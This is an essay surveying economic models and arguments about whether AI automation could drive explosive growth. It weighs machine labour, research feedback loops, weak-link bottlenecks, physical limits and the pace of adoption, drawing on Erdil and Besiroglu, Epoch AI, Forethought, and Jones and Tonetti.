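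Erdil and Besiroglu leave out the cost of robot bodies, which seems to me the biggest gap. Industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost around 100,000 dollars each. If every machine worker needed one and did one person's work with it, the total would be 115,000 dollars per worker, and the formula would give a required saving rate of 83 percent of output. If each robot worked around the clock and did the work of four people, its cost per worker would fall to 25,000 dollars and the required saving rate to about 40 percent. East Asian countries have saved that much, but the world as a whole has not. Chips wear out or become obsolete, so more saving is needed to replace them. At depreciation of 30 percent a year, Erdil and Besiroglu say, the saving rate would have to double from 20 to 40 percent. They also don't account for the rise in chip prices when everyone wants them at once.

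*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), from the policy research institute RAND, runs a growth model many times with different assumptions for the years 2025 to 2045. It compares AI tools that assist people with AI agents that do the work themselves and can copy themselves. The agents added 3.8 percentage points a year to growth on average, and 2.6 points in the median run. They added 25 points or more by 2045 only in runs where agents made up at least 90 percent of the research workforce. The two inputs that best predicted the difference were the rate at which computing power converts into agents and the share of output that goes into computing. These closely resemble *c* and *s* in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, so the wide spread of results is unsurprising.

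Another objection is that demand may not keep up. If the number of people stays the same while the number of machine workers multiplies, each person has to consume far more for output to grow. Twice as many people would want twice as many haircuts, but the same people with twice the income would not. Erdil and Besiroglu concede some of this and expect demand to limit growth if AI doesn't also speed up research. But they argue that consumption can still grow a lot before then. In most countries, giving everyone the standard of living of the wealthiest residents would multiply output by orders of magnitude without any new inventions.

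They also point out that explosive growth doesn't require a lasting change in the growth rate. Automating nearly all tasks could bring a single large jump in output. Under assumptions they consider plausible, output rises a hundredfold, even with some weak links, which are essential tasks that people still have to do. A hundredfold rise takes 17 and a half years at 30 percent a year. Spread over 40 years, it requires growth of only 12 percent a year, so whether the jump counts as explosive depends on how long automation takes. They think 30 to 40 years is about the slowest plausible transition.

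### Machines that have the ideas

So far *A*, the level of technology, has been held constant. The other route to explosive growth is research, which raises *A*. If machines can do research, some output can be spent on machine researchers that produce new ideas, which restores the ideas feedback loop.

Whether the loop makes growth accelerate depends on two numbers. Let *β* be the return to everything an economy can build more of: if the stock of machines and machine workers grows by 1 percent, output grows by *β* percent. Let *r* be the return to research: if research effort grows by 1 percent, technology eventually improves by *r* percent. Now double the inputs to both production and research. Output rises by a factor of 2^*β* from the extra machines and by 2^*r* from the extra ideas, so it more than doubles if

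*β* + *r* > 1

When that holds, each round of investment yields more than enough to repeat it on a larger scale, and each doubling of the economy takes less time than the last. Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.32 for *r*, from a study of American productivity by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so growth accelerates if *β* is above 0.68. If copying every factory and every worker doubles output, *β* is 1 and the condition holds easily. Limits on land or anything else people cannot make would lower *β*.

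This is a strong argument that growth would accelerate, but it gives little indication of when growth would reach 30 percent. With *β* equal to 1 and *r* equal to 0.32, the growth rate rises by about a quarter each time the economy doubles, compared with 46 percent in Roodman's model of the historical record. If machines had just taken over all work but were repaying their cost slowly, so that growth started at 3.3 percent, it would take more than 80 years to reach 30 percent. Starting from 10 percent, it would take about 21 years. The two routes depend on each other more than separate accounts of them tend to suggest, because a loop that starts slowly takes generations to have much effect.

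Research on AI may yield higher returns than research in general. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, where progress in one makes research in others more productive. Better software helps engineers design better chips, and better chips run more copies of the software. Higher output also pays for more research. In the model, growth accelerates without limit if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single sector's progress would be enough on its own.

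Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, with numbers chosen to match recent trends in AI progress. Fully automating software research and 5 percent of research elsewhere produced a growth singularity within six years. Weak links didn't change that result as long as automation spread to new tasks fast enough. The six-year figure is better read as an estimate of how soon limits outside the model would start to matter. The more useful finding is that so little automation outside software was enough. But that finding depends on recent AI trends continuing once people are no longer involved in the research, which nobody has observed yet.

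### How much research machines could do

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimated how fast the supply of AI researchers was growing. The computing power available for running AI systems was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power needed to run a system of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends meant that the number of AI "researchers" the world could run was growing 25-fold a year, while human research effort was growing by about 4 percent.

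The change is sudden because AI research effort grows much faster than human research effort. If AI does one thousandth as much research as people do, a year of 25-fold growth raises total research effort by about 6 percent, which hardly anyone would notice. Total effort rises by another 60 percent in the second year and almost tenfold in the third. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, training runs stop growing when AI matches human researchers and other progress slows, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year for the following decade.

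I trust the direction more than the figure of 25. The tenfold gain in efficiency is based partly on the falling price of matching an older model. Less than three years after GPT-3.5, OpenAI's model of late 2022, anyone could run a better model for one five-hundredth of GPT-3.5's original price. But researchers will want the newest systems, which cost more to run. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for experiments that take time and equipment only by requiring ten times as much thinking to compensate. That multiple is a guess, and a field that depends on drug trials could wait just as long for results with ten times the staff.

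Their estimate of when AI would catch up with human researchers relied partly on the length of task that AI models can complete, which was doubling about every seven months. METR, which measures this, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The faster pace bears on how soon the loop might start, but not on how many machine researchers there would be, since METR measures the length of task one system can complete.

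### What Epoch AI's simulation gives

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines machine labour and AI research in one simulation of the world economy. Investment in chips, and in research that makes chips and software more efficient, increases effective compute, which is raw computation adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute allows AI to do more tasks and provides more digital workers to do them. Digital workers, people and ordinary capital produce output, some of which is reinvested in chips and research. A single imaginary planner chooses each year's investment to maximise total consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less.

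Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They had expected weak links, which the default settings include, to hold growth down much longer. Growth can take off before AI can do everything because digital workers multiply so quickly on the tasks it can do.

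The default run also has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call far too aggressive to be plausible. So they added three frictions to the model: AI companies capture only part of the value of their research and invest less as a result, investors think there is an even chance that AI will never do more than 30 percent of tasks, and people who lose their work to AI never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and growth still becomes explosive at around full automation.

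The model's investment figure is more awkward. In the default run, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was 25 trillion dollars, about a quarter of world output. By comparison, Stargate, the data-centre project OpenAI had announced with its partners, came to 500 billion over several years. The model's figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about 50 trillion dollars a year, and whoever automates their work captures much of it. Adding the first two frictions lowers AI investment to about 15 percent of world output, still far more than companies spend. Potlogea and Ho take this partly as a sign that the world invests too little, but admit they can't pin down the reason for the gap. The other reading is that investors know something the model leaves out, such as how hard it is to turn more chips into useful work.

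The model's result depends mostly on three assumptions. The first is how much computing full automation requires, which nobody knows. The second is how much more computing it takes to automate the last tasks than the first. A wide gap spreads the effect over decades. The third is that every task sits on one scale of difficulty, so that plumbing and tax advice differ only in the amount of computing they need. Epoch AI lists the failure to distinguish manual from cognitive work among the model's limitations. I think it is the most serious one, for the same reason that robots matter so much in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation.

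Other omissions have the opposite effect. GATE has no technological progress outside AI, so automation never leads to a better battery or a cheaper way to make steel. Including such progress would often make growth accelerate towards infinity, which the planner's calculation can't handle. Models that only add machine workers tend instead to settle into fast but steady growth after full automation.

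### How fast factories could copy themselves

All these models assume that someone can build the machines as fast as the savings come in. According to Forethought, that would take an industrial base that mines its own materials, makes its own parts, and assembles the robots, factories and power stations that enlarge it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that, at current rates of making factories and robots, output could double every few years or even every few months. They take living things, some of which double in days or weeks, as proof that much faster copying is possible. But bacteria feed on material that other organisms have already prepared, and they don't have to make computer chips.

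The growth formula gives a way to check the first claim. If a complete set of machines could build its own copy in *T* years and put all its output into copying, the number of sets would double every 0.69 × *T* years. A doubling time of 2.6 years requires a copying time of about 3.8 years. If people consume 60 percent of output, the copying time must fall to about a year and a half. This figure covers the whole chain, including the mines and the machines that make machines, so building one factory quickly doesn't show that the whole chain could be copied as fast. Tesla delivered cars from its first Shanghai factory within a year of starting construction. The chipmaker TSMC started building its first advanced plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024.

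Delays between paying for a machine and using it can slow growth considerably, because the machine was paid for out of an earlier, smaller economy. Erdil and Besiroglu included investment delays of a few years in their model and found only a minor reduction in growth. The reduction is larger in the 30 percent case above. An average delay of one year lowers growth from 30 percent to about 23, and a delay of three years lowers it to about 17, which would still be faster than any large country has grown in peacetime.

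Proponents argue that China is a useful guide. Its economy grew by about 15 percent in its best years with human workers, so explosive growth would require only doubling that rate with the help of AI. This seems a fair point about feasibility, but China could buy machine tools from abroad, and the world as a whole cannot.

Robots are the part of the chain with the least history behind it. Manufacturers usually get better at making a new technology with practice. The price of solar panels, for example, has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, a drop of about 27 percent with every doubling. If robots followed the same curve, a tenfold price cut would take about 150 times as many robots, and people would have to help build the early ones. For this reason, Forethought expects a gradual start followed by faster growth.

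The supply of computer chips would have to grow too. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers, compared with a human labour force of about 3.6 billion. The hardware would have to grow 36-fold to match the human labour force. That would take about four years at the 2.5-fold yearly growth in Forethought's estimate.

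### What would stop it

Governments could try to stop explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu consider limits on large training runs, bans on AI in courtrooms or hospitals, and strict copyright rules on training data. The closest precedent they find is England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took the workers, machines and blueprints abroad anyway, and Parliament gave up the policy in the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that rules would probably delay explosive growth without preventing it, since any country that held back would forgo enormous wealth and military power. But the English ban was meant to keep a technology from foreigners. A government that wanted to slow AI at home would have different tools, including control over a small number of very large data centres.

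Physical limits are harder to dispute, but it is unclear how soon they would constrain growth. Towns and cities cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so built-up land could expand nearly 70-fold. If it grew in step with output, at 30 percent a year, it would cover all habitable land in 16 years. Building upwards and floating solar farms on water could reduce the land needed.

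The calculation is simpler for energy. People use about 20 terawatts, roughly 0.01 percent of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If energy use rose in proportion to output, it would equal all of that sunlight after 35 years of growth at 30 percent a year, or a little over 300 years at 3 percent. Different starting figures change the result little. Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates that allow only a thousandfold increase instead of ten thousandfold, and growth of 30 percent a year would then reach the limit after about 26 years.

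Heat would become a problem before sunlight ran out. A hundredfold increase in energy use, which takes less than 18 years at 30 percent annual growth, would release about 4 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface. If the energy came from a source such as nuclear fusion, rather than from sunlight that would have warmed the planet anyway, the heating would be about as strong as the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on the Earth would warm it by tens of degrees, according to Forethought. Moving industry into space would help for a while, because space-based solar farms could capture more than a billion times as much energy, enough for about another 80 years of growth at 30 percent.

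Seventeen years of explosive growth would multiply output almost a hundredfold, and the limits on Earth allow about that much even if nobody ever uses energy or land more efficiently. But they rule out explosive growth that lasts for centuries. Ordinary growth can't last forever either. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, calculated that 2 percent a year for another 8,200 years would make the economy about 3 × 10^70 times as large, more than the number of atoms in the galaxy.

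The usual reply to the energy limit on growth is that output measures value, which can rise without more energy. There is some truth in this. The United States uses about as much energy as it did in 2000, partly because it now imports more energy-intensive goods, while its economy has grown by more than half. Over a few centuries of slow growth, a steady fall in the energy used per dollar of output could postpone the limit a great deal.

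When output grows 30 percent a year, using less energy per unit of output makes little difference unless the fall is far steeper than any on record. If energy per unit fell by 1.5 percent a year, humanity would use all the sunlight reaching Earth in 37 years instead of 35. To keep energy use growing at only 3 percent a year, energy per unit would have to fall by about 21 percent every year, or nine tenths in a decade. That might be possible in software and medicine. It would be much harder in an economy that grows by copying factories, robots and data centres, which is the kind of growth expected under the machine-labour argument.

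## The case that growth would wait for people

In models of machine labour, growth reaches 30 percent a year only if machines take over nearly all the work. Many economists doubt that this will happen soon. They argue that as long as some steps in production move at human speed, those steps will hold back the rest, and the economy will grow at a pace people can follow even with very fast machines.

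The best-known illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded soon after launch in 1986 because cold weather had made its O-rings, rubber seals between two parts, too brittle to work. The quality of the other parts made no difference. In 1993 Michael Kremer, who built the population model of the long acceleration, based a theory of production partly on this accident. Economists now call a step whose failure can ruin the whole product a weak link.

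### When every task has to get done

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2019. In their model, production and research consist of many tasks, and machines take over more and more of them from people. Clancy gives a simple version. Suppose 2 percent growth requires a certain number of new inventions each year, and inventing them takes a long list of tasks, all of them necessary, from forming theories to working out how to manufacture the result. If machines took over half the tasks and finished them instantly, but the people who had done them stopped working, progress would be no faster, because the other half would take as long as before. If those people retrained and joined the remaining work, each remaining task would have twice the staff and the whole list would take half the time.

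Clancy then adds that inventing gets harder, so each task needs 1 percent more hours every year. If machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, the workers this frees roughly cover the extra hours, and growth stays at 2 percent. This would explain how Americans could automate so much in the twentieth century without growing any faster. Growth explodes in the model only if machines take over tasks much faster, or take over all of them.

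### What free software would add

How much a weak link holds back output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If it is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of one task leaves total output finite. Charles Jones has developed the model further with Christopher Tonetti, also an economist at Stanford. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if some tasks became free and unlimited while the inputs to all other tasks stayed the same. Output would rise by a factor of

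(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

where *s* is the share of spending that goes to those tasks and *σ* is the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is 1, so the factor is simply 1 / (1 − *s*). A journey works the same way. If waiting for a lift takes up 2 percent of someone's trip to work, an instant lift makes the trip only 2 percent shorter.

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so making it free would add about 2 percent to output. Ten years of growth at 30 percent would multiply output by 13.8. Matching that would require tasks worth about 93 percent of all spending to become free. The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities. Its third column assumes, as Jones and Tonetti do, that cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, accounts for a third of GDP.

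| Elasticity | Gain from free software | Gain from free cognitive work | Share of spending that must become free for a 13.8-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 percent | 11 percent | 99.997 percent |
| 0.3 | 0.9 percent | 19 percent | 99.8 percent |
| 0.5 | 2 percent | 50 percent | 93 percent |
| 0.75 | 6 percent | 238 percent | 58 percent |

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar figure from an essay by Jones. Replacing all cognitive labour, which the essay counts as half of all inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent. The formula gives the same result at an elasticity of 0.2, but at 0.5 GDP would double.

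Besiroglu's main objection is that the formula leaves out the people whose tasks AI takes over, who would do other work instead. If they and their equipment all moved into the remaining tasks, the exponent would rise from *σ* / (1 − *σ*) to 1 / (1 − *σ*). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the same expression for the most that a fixed number of human researchers could achieve with unlimited computing power. At an elasticity of 0.5, if AI did 90 percent of research tasks, that limit would be 100 times what the researchers could do alone.

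With this change, a 13.8-fold rise in output requires tasks worth 73 percent of spending to become free at an elasticity of 0.5, and 84 percent at 0.3, compared with 93 and 99.8 percent in the table. The new figures are too low, because they assume that every accountant can become a competent electrician and every office a workshop at no cost. The true requirement lies between the two sets of figures.

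Besiroglu claims that automating 75 percent of tasks could raise output 10- to 100-fold. If those tasks make up 75 percent of spending, the formula that includes freed labour gives a 16-fold rise at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and a 7-fold rise at 0.3. A 100-fold rise requires an elasticity of about 0.7. The lower end of his claim is reasonable, but the upper end requires tasks to replace one another more easily than Jones and Tonetti think they can.

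### How essential the tasks are

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. They can't observe it directly, so they rely on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which average 0.3 in one literature survey and run from 0.4 to 0.7 in more recent work. They treat these estimates as upper limits because part of the measured substitution comes from firms handing more tasks to machines.

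Their other evidence is the share of income that goes to computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their budgets on it. The share of American business income that went to computers rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom, but it has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Computing became so cheap that firms could use far more of it while spending a smaller share of their income on it, as they would if other tasks limited what they could do with it.

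This is good evidence about the computers people have had so far. Those computers did arithmetic, stored records and sent messages, but a person had to decide what they should calculate. It is weaker evidence about a system that can also decide what to calculate, because such a system would take over some of the human tasks that limited the value of computing.

### What automation did after 1950

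In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms do each task with people or with machines, whichever costs less. Suppose a person does a task for 100 dollars and a machine has just become good enough to do it for the same amount. A firm that switches saves nothing at first, but it saves later because the machine keeps improving and the person hardly does. If machines improve 3.6 percent a year faster than people, the machine will do the task for about 70 percent of the person's cost after ten years.

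Growth in total factor productivity is then a baseline plus capital's share of income multiplied by the gap between machine and human improvement. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti get

−0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 ≈ 1.2 percent a year

The baseline, −0.1, covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that affects productivity, so nearly all the growth came from the machines. Most of that growth depended on giving machines new tasks. If firms had used them only for the tasks machines already did in 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in productivity would have disappeared, because those tasks would have become so cheap that improving them further would have added little.

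The weakest part of this calculation is the measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how automated each task was in each decade. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If automation actually went half as fast as that, the gap between machine and human improvement could be as small as 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6, and the finding would largely vanish. Jones and Tonetti label the draft preliminary and warn that its numbers may change. The numbers have already changed, since Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts the gap at 5 points.

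### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then run the model forward from the present, with machines now helping to produce ideas as well as goods, which brings in the ideas feedback loop. They simulate two cases, both with an elasticity of 0.3.

In the slower case, machines keep improving relative to people as they have in private business since 1950. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend, and growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Growth keeps climbing after that, towards 19 percent a year.

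In the faster case, the whole economy automates like the computer industry, where machines have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. It reaches a singularity shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. If they must, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a percent a year.

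The faster case starts with growth at twice its actual rate, so it is more an experiment than a forecast. It shows how much weak links delay the explosion, which takes decades even when every machine improves as quickly as computers have. These numbers have also changed. In a talk on 1 May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) showed growth reaching 13 percent in the faster case. The draft from about five weeks earlier has it approaching 10 percent. The blog Bayesian Investor dates the 13 percent to 2040 and gives the newer version's elasticity as 0.2.

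Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that little in the model is specific to AI. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves all machines at once, so researchers can't concentrate on the tasks that slow everything else down, and AI research can't improve AI faster than it improves tractors. Coey also doubts that the model's research parameters will stay the same, since AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work. He would add digital workers as a separate input, with their number growing with investment. He would also let people and machines do a task together, so that better machines make people better at the work machines can't take over.

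Most of these changes would speed up automation. In Jones and Tonetti's terms, a digital worker that can do a person's task is a machine that has become good enough at it. Coey's proposal for joint work differs because it would raise output even where people remain essential. He admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them. Davidson and colleagues' model already includes one of these changes, separate research sectors.

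### Clancy's list of bottlenecks

Clancy suspects that "a billion little bottlenecks" would slow the machines. Many jobs require manual work, and capable robots may come late. Some skills exist only in people's practice, so a machine might have to learn them as slowly as an apprentice does, because the work doesn't produce data any faster. Crops need a season to grow and diseases take time to progress. Audiences have only so many hours in a day. People go to live concerts even though they could listen to the best performances ever recorded, and they may insist on human judges and politicians. New drugs need clinical trials, new buildings need planning permission, and lawyers and plumbers need licences. In politics, or in advertising for rival products, extra intelligence on one side may cancel out extra intelligence on the other.

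He doesn't think any one of these obstacles would prevent explosive growth, but he argues that they add up. Industries without obstacles would advance very quickly, their products would become cheap, and they would shrink as a share of the economy, while industries that resist automation would make up more and more of it. The falling share of income paid to computers is a small example of this.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that growth would also wait for people to check the machines' work. On this account, growth depends less on the cost of having a machine do a task than on the cost of having a person verify the result.

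Besiroglu replies that researchers can run many experiments at once. Engineers could launch a hundred different rocket designs together instead of launching one, studying the explosion and trying again a year later. With a thousand times as much thinking behind each trial, they could also design better experiments and replace some with simulations. Pfizer and BioNTech saved time on their Covid-19 vaccine by overlapping stages that companies usually complete one after another. They had their main result in November 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. But even with more than 40,000 volunteers, the last stage took over three months, because researchers had to wait for enough of them to catch the disease. Running trials in parallel shortens the search for a design that works more than the wait for any one result, and a treatment meant to slow ageing could take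 decades to test.

He also argues that bottlenecks attract investment. If AI did all office work cheaply while construction stayed slow, builders' prices would rise relative to everything else, and investors would spend heavily on automating construction. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) supports this with a model in which machines learn from data generated by their use. In the model, when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, capital flows towards those with the least data, and automation keeps spreading.

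Clancy accepts that the incentive exists but points out that it always has. Wages and research spending both rose throughout the twentieth century, yet growth did not accelerate. This is his strongest point, and it also applies to freed labour, since the dockers and typists whom machines replaced did move to other work. Besiroglu answers that earlier machines each automated a small part of production, and that engineers had to design every one and rearrange workplaces around it. A system that could do anything a person can might take over many tasks at once. The two disagree about whether AI has that breadth in practice, so Besiroglu's answer is convincing only to people who already expect such a system.

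On regulation, Besiroglu notes that the cost of training an AI system of a given ability was falling by about 60 percent a year, which would make any limit on training hard to enforce. Lower training costs don't get a drug approved or a building permitted, though. He thinks the potential gains are large enough to push governments to change those rules, but that one can't be confident about regulation either way.

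He doesn't answer Clancy on human service or zero-sum contests, but the formula gives some idea of how much they could matter. If people went on spending a tenth of their money on services that only people could provide, and everything else became free, then at an elasticity of 0.5 output could rise at most tenfold, or a hundredfold if everyone released from other work moved into those services. So a preference for human service might end a boom early, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent ten years of 30 percent growth.

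In 2023 Clancy put the chance of explosive growth at 10 to 20 percent, even if AI could do most of what people do. Besiroglu put it at 65 percent.

### How slowly new technology spreads

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will probably change the world about as much as electricity did, and over decades. They distinguish inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. A model that does well on a test belongs to the first stage. The later stages depend on how fast companies reorganise, professions change their habits, and courts settle who pays when something goes wrong. Better models hardly speed up these changes.

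Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but did badly in use. After such an experience, hospitals test the next tool for longer. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same caution will apply to much of the economy, and that AI systems will have to learn many jobs by doing them under supervision.

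Electric power is the main precedent for this view. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David, whom Rinehart (2026) quoted in testimony to a US Senate committee, called the change to factories built around electric motors "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". Most owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The big gains came mostly after the First World War, when owners gave each machine its own motor and laid out the building to suit the flow of work. Jones gives the more recent example of driverless cars, which completed a desert race held by the US military's research agency in 2005. More than twenty years later, most cars still have drivers.

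The precedent of electricity is less useful if AI systems work like employees. Factories had to change their buildings to benefit from electric motors, but they can hire a clerk without doing so. Software that could do everything a remote worker does could also get its instructions by email, as remote workers already do. The precedent is more convincing for systems that do only part of a job, because firms then have to reorganise the work around them. It is also more convincing for hospitals, schools and courts, where rules specify who may do what.

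Estimates of AI's effect on productivity over the next decade depend heavily on how many tasks firms will find worth automating. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, and by less than 0.53 percent once he allows for tasks that are hard for AI to learn. Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his assumptions and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. Economists differ this much even about existing technology, and neither estimate covers machines that can do everything people do.

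Some effects of AI could come quickly even if growth were slow. Jones argues in his essay that weak links could make the dangers arrive sooner, since damaging a single link can break the whole chain. An AI system that is superhuman only at software could add little to output and still help someone hack the financial system. He concludes that people would wait decades for the benefits but might have much less time to prepare for the harm.

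### The elasticity or the speed of automation

The two sides disagree about the elasticity and about how fast machines will take over tasks. Jones and Tonetti's two simulations suggest that the speed matters more. Both use an elasticity of 0.3 and differ mainly in how fast machines improve, yet one gives 2.5 percent growth in 2075 and the other a growth singularity before 2060.

Their algebra gives a more general answer. Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a number they call Φ, which is approximately

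Φ ≈ (*h* + *x* / (1 − *σ*)) / *g*

Here *h* is how fast people improve at their tasks, half a percent a year, *x* is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and *g* is the present growth rate of total output, 3 percent. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. At an elasticity of 0.3, this requires *x* to be at least 1.75 percent. The historical rate in private business is 1.7 percent, just below that threshold. In the computer sector the rate is about 4 percent, which is enough at any elasticity. Even at an elasticity of zero, where no task can make up for any other, the threshold is only 2.5 percent.

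The elasticity still determines how much output rises while people do part of the work. If tasks that made up three quarters of spending become free, output grows to 7 times its original size with an elasticity of 0.3, and to 16 times with an elasticity of 0.5. But a 16-fold rise is explosive only if it happens within about ten and a half years, and the hundredfold jump that Erdil and Besiroglu describe would also have to happen quickly.

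Bayesian Investor makes the same point from the optimists' side. Once the tasks that hold back output no longer need people, the elasticity between human and machine tasks stops mattering, and limits such as energy take over. On this view, the main question is when robots can do general physical work as well as a typical person. Bayesian Investor expects this around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. It thinks the slower simulation implies that such robots arrive in the 2040s or later, and that this difference in timing explains nearly all of the disagreement about growth.

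This explains the dispute better than the elasticity alone does, but it is too simple. AI can become capable much faster than firms automate their work, and Clancy, Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly writing about that delay. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. A robot that can rewire an old house in a laboratory in 2030 would support Bayesian Investor's view of capability. It would be much weaker evidence of how many houses robots will have rewired by 2040, because that also depends on the price of the robots, on building inspectors and on whether homeowners let them in.

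## The case that a century of change would fall within a decade

Britain and the United States took about 70 years, from 1880 to 1950, to bring electricity into their factories and homes. At ten times the pace, they would have taken seven. Davidson uses this example to explain what people would experience if the economy grew 30 percent a year. Each year would bring as much improvement in housing, medical care, computers and software as ten years do now. Engineering, farming and the life sciences would also advance ten times as fast on average.

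His other example is the mobile phone. The first one on sale, in 1983, cost about 10,000 dollars and took ten hours to charge for half an hour of use. By 2021 around 3.5 billion people used smartphones. At ten times the pace, that change would have taken about four years. Phone companies have launched a new generation of network roughly every ten years since 1991, so at that pace they would launch one every year, or two during a two-year phone contract.

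Davidson counts the time people take to adopt an invention as well as to make it. His seven years would therefore have to include factory owners tearing out their shafts and belts and rebuilding around electric motors, which was the slow part the first time. If firms still reorganise that slowly, growth will probably not reach 30 percent at all, since an invention adds little to output until somebody buys it. But the buyer need not be a household. In an economy of machines that build machines, much of the output would be robots, power stations and data centres, so output could grow by 30 percent in a year without any improvement in the goods households buy.

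### 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed

In the same Forethought paper that estimates the supply of machine researchers, MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the compressed century by imagining everything new between 1925 and 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. Their list includes the structure of DNA, penicillin, the contraceptive pill, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and the internet, as well as political changes such as the spread of fascism, decolonisation and second-wave feminism.

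If history since 1925 had run ten times as fast, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific would have taken place in late 1925, and astronauts would have walked on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months. Thirty former colonies would have become independent and written constitutions within a year. The Manhattan Project would have started in October 1926, and the Americans would have dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later.

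If a century of events were compressed into a decade, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer whose captain wrongly believed that war had begun, would have less than an hour to talk him out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

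Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, later wrote that if the president and his advisers had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is the best evidence in the thought experiment, because he took part in the discussions and 24 hours is close to the 31 hours of the compressed crisis. But it is one man's recollection, and he had reason to think well of the time they took to decide.

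### Why the speed-up has to be uneven

If everything sped up equally, nothing important would change. Kennedy would think ten times as fast, so his 20 minutes would feel like more than three hours, and history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that whether such a change would mean anything is a philosophical question.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that technology would speed up while people would not, which they call asymmetric acceleration. Speeding up technology has the same effect as slowing people down, so they offer a second version of the thought experiment. In it, the inventions of 1925 to 2025 still arrive over a hundred years, but everyone is awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day. People would have a tenth of the usual time to understand each invention, argue about it and decide what to do.

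Some institutions also work to fixed timetables. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and it held the one on Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the company reported its trial results. If technology advanced ten times as fast, it would advance as much in those 15 days as it does now in five months.

The two versions of the experiment don't fit together very well. If people don't speed up, a crisis whose pace depends on them would last as long as before. Diplomats would still need 13 days to settle the Cuban missile crisis, and in that time technology would advance about as much as it now does in four months, which would hardly affect the outcome. New weapons could shorten a crisis, as missiles that cross an ocean in half an hour did when they replaced bombers that needed most of a day. But that depends on which weapons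 people invent, and they could invent the same ones in a slow century.

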